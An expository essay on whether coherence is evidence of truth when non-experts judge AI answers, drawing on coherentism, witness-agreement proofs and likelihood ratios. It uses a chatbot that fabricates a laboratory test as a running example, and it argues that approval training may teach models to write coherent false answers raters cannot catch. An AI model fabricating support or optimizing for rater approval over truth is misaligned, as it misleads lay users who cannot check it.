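# Coherence as evidence of truth when non-experts judge AI output

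## What a non-expert can check in an AI answer

People who ask an AI system a question often lack the knowledge to verify the answer. They are non-experts, or lay judges, on that question, however much they know about other subjects. They can still check whether the answer is coherent, meaning that its parts don't contradict each other and its reasons, if true, would support its conclusion. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how coherence relates to truth. This debate now matters in practice because language models write coherent prose on any subject, including subjects on which they are wrong, and their developers train them partly on ratings from people who may also be unable to check the facts.

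Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether leaving a phone on the charger overnight harms the battery. The chatbot answers that it does, and that the battery will wear out about twice as fast. It explains that lithium-ion cells, the kind in phones, age faster when they sit at full charge, and that heat also ages them, and a phone warms up on the charger. It also cites a 2019 test in which a consumer laboratory in Hamburg charged forty phones overnight for a year and found that they lost twice as much capacity as forty others that it unplugged at 80 percent. The claims about full charge and heat are true, but the model made up the Hamburg test.

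An internal-consistency check compares a source's statements only with each other, using no outside facts. A reader who checks these sentences this way will find no contradiction. The reader can also ask whether the reasons, if true, would support the conclusion. A careful reader may notice that full charge and heat explain why overnight charging does some harm, but only the Hamburg test yields the figure of two. The answer is therefore complete only because it includes the fabricated sentence about that test.

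A non-expert can also check whether an answer fits what they already believe, which brings in information from outside the answer. Sperber et al. (2010) describe how hearers guard against misinformation, and distinguish doubts about a source's competence or honesty from doubts about content. Hearers check content against only the few background beliefs that come to mind as they interpret the sentence. If you think Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you that Gil is 22, you notice the clash because you know how long medical training takes. The phone owner has felt a warm phone, so the remark about heat fits. But a non-expert has no beliefs about Hamburg laboratories that would conflict with the invented test.

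A speaker can also exploit this kind of check. In an example that Sperber et al. adapt, Barbara thinks that Steve, a friend of hers and Andy's, has a girlfriend. She expects Andy to doubt it, so she mentions Steve's many recent trips to New York. Andy takes her word for the trips, and they make it easier for him to believe that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara is honest, but invented trips would have worked just as well.

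The phone owner cannot tell from the answer whether the test happened. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), an evaluation of generative AI for people managing type 2 diabetes, notes that professionals may catch a system's mistakes because they know the field, while lay patients have little basis for distinguishing fluent language from sound medicine.

### Consistency, support and fluency

Coherence is the degree to which a set of claims is free of contradiction and the claims support or explain one another. Consistency alone, meaning freedom from contradiction, is a weak requirement. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that two propositions can each be consistent with a given set but inconsistent with each other. For example, "overnight charging doubles the wear" and "overnight charging adds a tenth to the wear" are each consistent with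 the facts about heat and full charge, but at most one of them is right.

Mutual support is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* follows several attempts. The philosopher A. C. Ewing, in 1934, required that each claim follow logically from the rest taken together, which almost nothing in ordinary life does. C. I. Lewis, in 1946, asked only that the rest make each claim more probable:

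P(claim | all the other claims) > P(claim)

Suppose a robbery suspect, John, was at the scene, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. None of these claims follows from the others, but each is more likely if the others are true, so they pass Lewis's test. The chatbot's answer also passes, including its claim about the Hamburg laboratory, because a laboratory is more likely to have found that overnight charging doubles the wear if it really does.

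Lewis's test passes some sets of statements that are plainly incoherent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines a place where all and only students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. Someone describes a murder suspect as a student who likes parties and an octogenarian who watches birds. The description passes because each trait follows from another, even though the first two traits make the other two very unlikely. Under Laurence BonJour's longer list of criteria (1985), a system is less coherent if it splits into clusters with few connections between them, as this description does, or if it leaves anomalies unexplained. BonJour says little about how to weigh the criteria against each other, so deciding which account is more coherent often remains a matter of judgment.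 For a long AI answer to be coherent, its paragraphs have to be connected to each other as well as internally coherent.

Fluency is how easily a reader can take in a text. It depends on the wording, whereas coherence is a relation between claims, so a text can have either without the other. AI researchers sometimes mix the two. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a study of language models' behavior, gives an AI grader instructions that define coherence as intelligibility, grammatical readability, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought, which combines fluency with coherence. The same instructions include a warning that a coherent answer can contain fabricated claims, which is true whether coherence is defined this way or only as a relation between claims.

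Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people, none of whom claimed expertise in the topics, to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were fluent fabrications, including one about silk-making under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. When readers saw the text with no label or sign of its sources, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true texts 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43). One participant reported going by "how the text was worded and flowed."

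That result may not carry over to the mistakes a chatbot makes unprompted, because the researchers wrote the fabrications themselves to match the true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. The bare fabrications were also about silk and matcha, while the bare true text was about quantum computing, so the effect of truth can't be separated from the effect of topic. And fabrications this polished are presumably coherent as well as fluent, so the ratings can't show how much each quality mattered. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) is consistent with the result. Its evaluators recognized fewer chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and more fluent.

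### Coherence and truth

Philosophers use the word "coherence" in two different theories, one about truth and one about justification. According to the coherence theory of truth, a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. Under its main rival, the correspondence theory, a proposition is true when it matches how things are. Coherentism is the theory of justification, according to which a belief is justified, or reasonable to hold, because it coheres with the believer's other beliefs. Most modern coherentists don't accept the coherence theory of truth.

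One objection to the coherence theory of truth, which goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1907, is that a false proposition can also cohere with some set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Jane Austen was hanged for murder." Defenders reply that the relevant set is what people actually believe, what they would believe at the end of inquiry, or what an all-knowing being would believe. Even if they are right, the sentences in a single AI answer do not become true by agreeing with one another. Nicholas Rescher's more modest view, that coherence is a good but fallible test of truth, could still apply to such an answer.

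Two old objections also apply to that possibility. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation inside a system, so a system can be coherent without any connection to reality. Comparing the chatbot's sentences with one another doesn't check them against a real battery. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, one can conceive of another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. In the phone example, a contradictory answer takes about a minute to write: overnight charging does no measurable harm, because the phone's circuitry stops the current once the battery is full, many phones now hold at 80 percent until morning, and a laboratory in Lyon found no difference after a year. (The Lyon finding is also invented.) A reader who has only the two answers has no reason to prefer either.

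Most influential coherentists have responded by giving special standing to beliefs close to experience. Lewis required every report to have a little credibility of its own, which coherence could amplify but not create. His model case was a group of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story, and the argument depends heavily on their independence. Lewis expressly excluded a coherent set that someone "fabricated out of whole cloth." Olsson adds that a well-composed novel is usually untrue and may cohere far better than reality does. The answer about the phone is closer to the novel than to the witnesses, since one system wrote the conclusion and the reasons for it together.

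A language model's output is still more connected to the world than a novelist's plot. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) treats this connection as a matter of degree. There are many ways to discover an error in the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" when it is based on a calibrated instrument with logs and standards, but few when a model working from text alone writes it because such numbers suit the genre. The sentence might be true in both cases. Reynolds also grants that training text records much observation, measurement and correction, and that models can inherit the effects. These effects should be strong for stable facts that many texts repeat, and weak for obscure sources, recent events, exact quantities and citations. Reynolds presents this as a prediction from a philosophical account, but it describes the phone answer well, since many pages explain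 that heat ages batteries and none reports the Hamburg test. A search tool can supply some of what is missing if it finds the right record.

### How much a passed check shows

A weak test can still provide some information. The standard measure of how much is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an invented example, a reader collects 200 chatbot answers, later learns that 100 were right and 100 wrong, and sorts them by whether they were coherent.

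| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hang together | 90 | 60 |
| Do not hang together | 10 | 40 |

Right answers pass the check 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 60 percent, so the likelihood ratio of passing is 90/60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so an answer that had a 50 percent chance of being right now has a 60 percent chance. Failing the check is stronger evidence. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, 10 right ones and 40 wrong ones fail, so failing lowers the chance from 50 percent to 20.

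How strongly coherence supports an answer depends on how many wrong answers pass the check. If only 10 of them had passed, the ratio would have been 9, and a coherent answer would have been right nine times in ten. If 90 had passed, the ratio would have been 1, and coherence would have been no evidence that an answer was right. Olsson notes in a footnote that evidence raises the probability of a claim exactly when the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which means the ratio is above 1.

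The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. In the table, a reader who accepts every coherent answer accepts 60 of the 100 wrong ones, a rate of 60 percent. Each of those 60 acceptances is a case of overreliance. This rate is easily confused with what *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table that is 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. If the model improves until 900 answers in 1,000 are right and the reader's habits stay the same, the reader accepts 810 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and false trust falls to about 7 percent. The false-positive rate is still 60 percent, because the reader is no better at catching errors, which are now just less common. The AI in that study was right half the time, so the study's false-trust figures would not hold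 for a model that is usually right.

### Training on approval

How many wrong answers get past a non-expert depends partly on how developers trained the model. Approval training teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In a comparison that the survey reproduces, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma," and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The rater prefers the second, and the label records that choice but not the reason for it. Developers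 use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73 percent. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Facts affect the scores only so far as raters know them and reward them. Some newer variants replace the raters with an AI, and others use rewards that a program can verify, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests.

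Three claims about coherence are easy to confuse, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The first is that coherence is some evidence of truth, meaning the ratio is above 1, at least under conditions that someone can state. The second is that people give it too much weight, treating a ratio of 1.5 as if it were 9. The third is that training may make coherence less informative. If raters reward coherent answers and cannot see which are false, models may learn to write coherent false answers, which would move the 60 in the table toward 90. In practice, asking again, or asking about something related, might reveal inconsistencies in some false answers but not in others. A phone owner who can't test batteries would still want to know what could have exposed the Hamburg test.

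## When agreement between sources supports a claim

If three strangers separately describe the same car leaving a robbery, most people will believe them, including those who would have doubted any one of them alone. C. I. Lewis used a case like this as his model. Witnesses who are telling the truth can be expected to agree, but Lewis argued that false witnesses who haven't conferred are very unlikely to choose the same story, because each has an enormous number to choose from. He compared the coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot.

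In 1985 Laurence BonJour agreed with Lewis that the witnesses must be independent, but rejected his requirement that each report have a little credibility of its own. He wrote that if the witnesses are really independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required," because enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only explanation for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether coherence can justify beliefs from scratch. BonJour needed it to, because he wanted coherence alone to justify a whole system of beliefs. A non-expert who has no idea whether a source is reliable faces a small version of the same problem. On BonJour's view, that person could reach a justified belief just by seeing that independent reports agree.

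### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer published a proof in 1997 that BonJour's claim conflicts with probability theory, at least on one natural reading of it. Let A be the claim, and let E1 and E2 stand for the first and second witness reporting it. Independence here means conditional independence. Once the truth or falsity of A is given, one report makes the other no more or less likely:

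P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)

P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

Reports from witnesses who are independent in this sense can still be good predictors of each other. Poston (2021) gives an example in *Coherence & Confirmation* of a son who reports a leak in the bathroom. His father now expects his daughter to report it too, even if the children haven't spoken to each other, because a real leak would lead both of them to mention it.

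A report is worthless by itself if it leaves the probability of the claim where it was:

P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A)

Bayes's theorem gives P(A | E1) = P(E1 | A) × P(A) / P(E1). If a report E1 is worthless, P(A | E1) equals P(A), so P(E1 | A) must equal P(E1). Since P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | A) and P(E1 | not A), P(E1 | not A) must also equal P(E1). A worthless report is therefore equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

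Because the two reports are conditionally independent, the probability that both witnesses report the claim is P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A) if it is true and P(E1 | not A) × P(E2 | not A) if it is false. Each witness is as likely to report the claim if it is false as if it is true, so the two products are equal and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A). Each additional witness of the same kind multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so adding more doesn't change the result.

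Olsson extended the proof in 2002 to reports that support each other without saying the same thing. For example, Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The claims fit together well, but if neither report alone changes the probability of its own claim, and the reports are independent, then together they don't change the probability that both claims are true. This version is closer to an AI answer, whose sentences mostly explain each other and seldom repeat the same claim.

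Agreement between independent sources can strongly support a claim if each source is more likely to report the claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.2, and each source reports it 60 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. Three reports raise the odds from 1:4 to 27:4, which is a probability of about 0.87.

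Now suppose the second witness copies the first 80 percent of the time and otherwise reports independently. The second witness then backs up the first with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the claim is true, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it is false. The second report now multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.1 instead of 3.

| Reports heard | Probability that the claim is true |
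|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| One | 0.43 |
| Two, independent | 0.69 |
| Three, independent | 0.87 |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 0.50 |
| Two, the second copying 80 percent of the time | 0.45 |
| Two, the second always copying | 0.43 |
| Any number, independent, each equally likely either way | 0.20 |

Even partial copying between sources can remove most of the support that their agreement gives a claim. Olsson says that a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of agreement without destroying it, and cites a proof by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that a witness who only copies adds nothing. Olsson also notes that coherence adds nothing when every report is certain to be true. It helps only when sources are somewhat but not fully reliable.

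A later model of Olsson's, which Poston sets out, may partly explain why BonJour's claim looked plausible. In the model, two witnesses name Forbes as the culprit, and either both are perfectly reliable or both pick names at random. With illustrative figures of 100 equally likely suspects and a 10 percent chance that the witnesses are reliable, the first accusation raises the probability that Forbes did it from 1 percent to about 11 percent, and the second raises it to about 92 percent. Someone who has heard only the first accusation is still almost 90 percent sure that Forbes is innocent and might easily say that the accusation has no credibility, even though it has made his guilt about eleven times as probable. If there is no chance that the witnesses are reliable, the probability stays at 1 percent even after both accusations.

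### Attempts to rescue BonJour

Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, called it a powerful challenge to coherence theories. In 2011, however, he withdrew his claim that his own proof refuted coherentism. The mathematics was correct, but he no longer thought that coherentists had to accept its assumptions.

Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, explains that the purpose of conditional independence was to exclude a second witness who simply repeats the first. A weaker condition is enough for that. Given the first report, the second witness need only be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false:

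P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not A)

Under this condition, two reports that are worthless individually can together support a claim. Suppose the claim again starts at 0.2, and each witness reports it 20 percent of the time whether or not it is true. If it is false, the witnesses act independently, so both report it only 4 percent of the time. If it is true, they always act together, so both report it 20 percent of the time. One report leaves the probability at 0.2, but two raise it to 0.56. This example meets Lewis's definition of independence, which covers only the case in which the claim is false. BonJour's claim, which Lewis rejected, is therefore consistent with Lewis's own notion of independence.

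In the example, both witnesses stay silent 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 64 percent of the time if it is false, so their joint silence raises the claim's probability to 0.24. Huemer proved that joint silence always raises the probability under the weaker condition if single reports are worthless and two together are not. This is a problem because few coherentists would want to say that a claim gains support when nobody makes it.

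Huemer redefines a worthless report as one that makes no difference when the other witness fails to back it up, so that P(A | E1, not E2) = P(A). The revised conditions are consistent with one another and don't imply that a witness's silence supports the claim. But they do imply that a single report has the individual credibility Lewis asked for, which is much of what BonJour wanted to deny. Someone who has heard only the first witness knows that the second will either agree, which raises the probability, or not agree, which leaves it unchanged. The probability after one report is an average of those two outcomes, so it is already higher than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the new conditions separate coherentism from the usual way of applying probability theory, because they drop conditional independence, the basis of Bayesian networks, which are a standard tool in computer science.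 Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

Other defenders have looked for cases the proof doesn't cover. Duddy's *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2013) shows that it doesn't apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* examines whether the need for individual credibility counts against coherentist justification at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim at even odds. This reading makes BonJour's position consistent, but a report that raises a claim's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples its odds, so it would be strange to call that report worthless.

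A more radical option is to represent coherence without probability. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, does this with ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard. A person sorts claims into those to accept and those to reject. The sorting scores a point for each explanatory link between two accepted claims and for each conflict between an accepted claim and a rejected one. With a single witness of unknown reliability, the hypotheses that she is truthful and that she is misleading both score 2. With two witnesses, the hypotheses must also explain why the reports agree and why nobody has seen the witnesses in contact. Accepting that both are truthful and independent scores 12, and no other choice scores higher. This result fits BonJour's view that two agreeing reports favor a claim even when one report alone does not.

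The margin is small, though. Accepting that both witnesses are misleading and colluding scores 11. The one-point difference arises because the witnesses' independence explains why nobody has seen them in contact. Without that evidence, the two accounts tie. Poston also considers Tim and Tam, who each decide what to report by flipping a coin, and agrees that their matching reports show nothing. That case includes no hypothesis that they are telling the truth. ECHO therefore supports BonJour only where the witnesses might be reliable, and in Olsson's model that possibility already gives a single report some weight.

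In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston tries to defend BonJour within probability theory, using an example from his own life. One night he saw a strange shadow in his toddler's room and dismissed it. A day later the toddler said something like "snake," and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said it too. Both children often pretended to see animals. He took none of these events seriously until after the third, when a search turned up a snake. Poston argues that each event was irrelevant until its coherence with the others made it relevant. His critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have adjusted their beliefs very slightly at each step. Poston answers that people reasonably take some things for granted. For example, someone certain that a coin is fair can't learn otherwise by ordinary updating, even from 723 heads in 1,000 flips, and has to reconsider that certainty.

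Poston seems right about how people come to notice evidence, but has to change the standard rule for updating on new evidence so that a person can return to more basic standards and replace the old probabilities. And after reconsidering, the father thinks the shadow and the children's remarks were each a sign of the snake, so they still had to be connected to the snake for their agreement to count as evidence.

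### One model's answer as testimony

One system writes every sentence in a chatbot's answer, even when the sentences seem to agree like separate witnesses. In the phone example, the sentences about chemistry and the Hamburg test seem to back up the opening claim that overnight charging doubles the wear. But a language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, which here includes that claim.

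Conditional independence fails here because, once the figure of two is in the answer, the following sentences will probably support it whether or not it is right. Explanatory text usually continues that way. Suppose a supporting sentence follows 95 percent of the time in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the opening claim starts with a probability of 0.2 and the model's assertion of it counts like one witness in the table, that probability rises to 0.43 after the first sentence and stays there after the second and third. A reader who counts the three sentences as independent witnesses arrives at 0.87.

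The dependence may be only partial, since good support may be harder to find for a false claim. If a convincing supporting sentence follows a true claim 95 percent of the time and a false claim 80 percent of the time, that second sentence raises the claim's probability from 0.43 to 0.47. The gain is still small, and its size depends on how easily a model can support its own mistakes, which philosophy can't determine.

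Huemer uses a similar contrast to argue that the support reports give a claim depends on more than their content. Two witnesses who independently assert something support it more than one witness who asserts it twice, although the content is the same. Duddy is interested in agreement on incidental details, which also loses its value as evidence when there is only one author. If two strangers both mention a broken taillight, the match needs explaining, but a chatbot that mentions Hamburg in its second paragraph and again in its fourth has only stayed consistent with itself.

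Poston's method gives a similar result. A reader of the phone answer can't count "no observed contact" as evidence, because the sentences have the same author. If the reader replaces it with "one author wrote everything," collusion gets the point for explaining it, and the misleading account wins 12 to 11. That result is too harsh, because a well-informed author also writes sentences that agree, and Poston's list of explanations omits that possibility. But it shows how much his defense of coherence depends on separate sources.

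A single model's answer can still be strong evidence. If a model is right nine times in ten about batteries, its conclusion is strong evidence, and would be equally strong without an explanation. A second opinion helps to the extent that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Reynolds proposes measuring this by how often a checker makes the same error when the original is wrong. Another model trained on much the same text may therefore add less than it appears to. The strength of one model's answer as evidence depends mostly on Lewis's other condition, that the source have some credibility to begin with.

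### Whether a model has any initial credibility

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, are "coherence engines" that don't track truth. By coherence they mean the smooth continuation of text, which is broader than mutual support between claims. They say a model places "Socrates," "Plato" and "Athens" close together because the words often occur together, and has no other information about them. This produces sentences that look accurate when the training text covers a subject well, but when coverage is thin, the model fills the gap with something that fits, such as the biography of a scholar who never existed. They conclude that only an outside check can remove such fabrications. In their experiments, they used a system that compared claims with a structured set of facts and blocked answers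 that failed.

Their account explains the Hamburg test well, but it doesn't show that a model's output is no evidence of truth. A thermometer has no concept of heat, yet its reading is evidence of the temperature because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. The output of a model that only follows patterns in text can be evidence in the same way if those patterns depend on the facts. Engineers have tested how heat affects batteries and have written about it many times. If heat were harmless, they would have written something else, and a chatbot trained on that text would have produced a different sentence. The chatbot's sentence therefore has a likelihood ratio above 1, whether or not the model understands it.

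Some evidence also suggests that models contain more than associations between words. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed. Reynolds is cautious about generalizing from this result, because a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, whereas most text leaves out a great deal about the world.

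In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model carry out two technical tasks and state its diagnosis and proposed fix at each step. The first task was to make computer programs run faster, guided only by indirect hardware measurements. The model's explanations matched the measured changes 41 percent of the time, although its actions succeeded 72 percent of the time. The second task was to tune the training of neural networks, where the model could see directly how well training was going. Its explanations matched 90 percent of the time, and its actions succeeded 60 percent of the time. In one case from the first task, the model explained that its change would reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data. The program sped up by as much as 1.3 percent, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

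Chacón Sartori takes the figure of 41 percent to show that coherence is not enough for justification. The figure does count against the view that a coherent explanation must be correct. It doesn't show that coherence is no evidence of correctness, because he never measured coherence. He assumed it was constant, on the grounds that the required format forced the model to reason consistently. There were no incoherent explanations to compare, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from his results. The two tasks also differed in more than what the model could observe. Still, Lewis would have expected the contrast between 41 and 90 percent. The explanations had the same form in both tasks, and they were right far more often where the model had better access to the facts.

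A chatbot that answers from memory gets its facts from its training text. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model is only as reliable as its training data, and that a model trained on inaccurate or badly reasoned text will reproduce the errors. This supports the view that models have some credibility, since much of what people write comes from those who know their subject. It also means that a model's credibility on a given subject depends on how accurate its training text is on that subject.

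Reynolds specifies that a model inherits credibility about batteries only if people corrected what they wrote by checking it against batteries, and only if the effects of those corrections survive training. A large amount of human-written text isn't enough. Dense propaganda also leaves lasting patterns in a model, but propagandists corrected it for persuasiveness and party discipline. After training ends, new discoveries can't reach the model unless it has a current source of information. If phone makers switched to a battery that tolerated heat, a model without one would keep producing the old sentence.

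Good sources don't guarantee a good answer either, because a model can combine accurate texts into a statement that none of them contains. The Hamburg sentence resembles a test report only in form, and a model could have written it just as easily if overnight charging did no harm.

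## Whether more coherent accounts are more likely to be true

Agreement counts as evidence when sources report independently and each has some credibility. Even then, a reader choosing between two accounts needs to know whether the more coherent one is more likely to be true. Coherence is truth-conducive if more coherent accounts are more likely to be true, other things equal. Philosophers have tried to settle whether it is with proofs since the 1990s, and they first had to decide how to measure coherence.

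### Two measures

Olsson rejects the simplest measure of coherence, the probability that all of an account's claims are true, using an example about witnesses to a robbery. Suppose we add that there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name Steve, the probability that both are right is 0.1, before counting their testimony as evidence. If one instead says that Steve, Martin or David did it and the other says Steve, John or James, both are right only if Steve did it, so the probability is again 0.1. But the first two witnesses agree completely, while the second two hardly agree at all.

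Olsson and D. H. Glass each suggested in 2002 that one could measure how far the claims overlap:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is 1 if the claims amount to the same thing and 0 if they can't both be true. Tomoji Shogenji had proposed another measure in 1999:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

One measure of coherence divides the probability that two claims are both true by what that probability would be if they had no bearing on each other. A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means each claim makes the other more likely.

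| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name Steve | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both say Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says Steve, Martin or David, the other Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The overlap measure and Shogenji's measure give different results on whether two witnesses who name the same man give more coherent testimony than two who name the same three men. Olsson suggests that the overlap measure captures how much the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

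Each measure also fails to track truth in some cases. If two people report that a die came up one, their overlap is 1. If a hundred people watched, and 99 report a one while the last reports "one or two," the overlap drops to 0.5, yet anyone would be more confident of a one after hearing the hundred reports. Shogenji's measure gives the right result for the die, but it gives only a neutral score of 1 to two reports of something that was bound to be true.

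### What added detail does

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that greater coherence doesn't make an account more likely to be true. Adding a claim that explains the others often makes an account more coherent, but it also gives the account one more way to be false. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin explains how both pieces of evidence could be right, but the whole account is now true only if the twin exists.

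The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler case. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, of which 500 are birds. Twenty of the birds can't fly, and 18 of those are penguins. None of the other 500 animals can fly. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2 percent. Adding that Tweety is a penguin lowers the probability of the account to 1.8 percent but raises its coherence on Shogenji's measure from 0.08 to 3.8.

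Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had compared the wrong probabilities. Jane, Carl and Rick have actually spoken, and their reports are evidence. The comparison should be between

P(bird, can't fly | Jane's and Carl's reports)

and

P(bird, can't fly, penguin | all three reports)

The longer account can then be more probable. Suppose the three report independently, and each is ten times as likely to make the report if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that both are right is 17 percent, because it is more likely that one of them made a mistake. After Rick has spoken, the probability that all three are right is 64 percent, because both Carl and Rick would have to be wrong if Tweety were an ordinary flying bird.

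Rick's remark has this effect only because he is a separate source. Suppose Carl had heard Jane and added, "So it must be a penguin." The account would contain the same three claims and be just as coherent. But Carl's inference would provide no new information about Tweety, so the probability that all three claims are true would be 18/20 of 17 percent, or about 15 percent.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, make a similar point with a murder case. One source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. If all three saw only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest from it, the fit between their reports is no evidence that they are true.

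A chatbot that explains its own answer is usually in Carl's position. The Hamburg test, like Carl's "penguin," makes the answer more coherent without adding a source. Longer answers also have more chances to be wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the whole answer has only about a 36 percent chance of being right.

That doesn't make the conclusion of a long answer less likely to be true than the same conclusion stated alone. An invented detail can accompany a true conclusion, and the detail about Hamburg has no effect on whether heat ages batteries. Length is a concern for a reader who wants to rely on everything in the answer, but one who only wants the conclusion can mostly ignore the surrounding detail, unless the model would have had trouble producing such detail for a false conclusion.

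### Two impossibility theorems

Bovens and Olsson answered Klein and Warfield, but they didn't show that coherence is truth-conducive. That would require a measure of coherence on which the higher-scoring account is always more probable given the reports, as long as the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable for both accounts, and two theorems rule out any such measure.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published their impossibility result in a book in 2003. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann 2006) gives a short version, which compares two sets of three claims. The sources are equally reliable for both sets, and before any source reports, the probability that all three claims are true is 5 percent in both. The sets differ in how the remaining 95 percent is divided among the cases in which one, two or three claims are false.

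| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability that all are true after the reports, if each report has a likelihood ratio of 10 | 61% | 65% |
| The same, with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 17% | 15% |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so with a ratio of 10 the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. Poor sources make two mistakes fairly often, which makes set B less probable. Which set is more probable therefore depends on how good the sources are. But a coherence measure depends only on what the claims say and how probable they are, so it must rank the two sets the same way for all sources. Ranking A above B is wrong when the sources are good, and ranking B above A is wrong when they are poor.

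Olsson (2005) objects in *The Impossibility of Coherence* that Bovens and Hartmann's proof doesn't rule out a measure that scores the two sets as equally coherent. The proof does rule this out under their own definition, which requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable, but not under Olsson's, which only restricts cases where one set scores higher. The problem also arises only with three or more claims. With two, the existing measures rank pairs correctly if both the reliability and the prior probability are held fixed.

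Olsson's own theorem uses only two independent witnesses who say the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, and an unreliable witness makes the report with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability. Olsson holds fixed the chance that a witness is reliable, r, but lets the claim's prior probability, h, vary. He argues that h can't be held fixed because coherence may depend on it. When two witnesses agree completely, for example, Shogenji's measure is simply 1/h. The probability of the claim after both reports is

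(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

With the ten suspects, this formula gives the following results.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Both name Steve | Both say Steve, Martin or David |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

An ignorant witness would name Steve only one time in ten, so a match on Steve is good evidence that the witnesses know something. But it was also less likely from the start that Steve did it than that one of the three men did. Which effect is stronger depends on r. For any given r, the final probability is lowest when the prior h equals r/(1 + r), and it rises on both sides of that point. When r is 10 percent, the low point is about 9 percent, below both priors, so the claim about the three men ends up more probable. When r is 50 percent, the low point is 33 percent, above both priors, so the claim about Steve ends up more probable.

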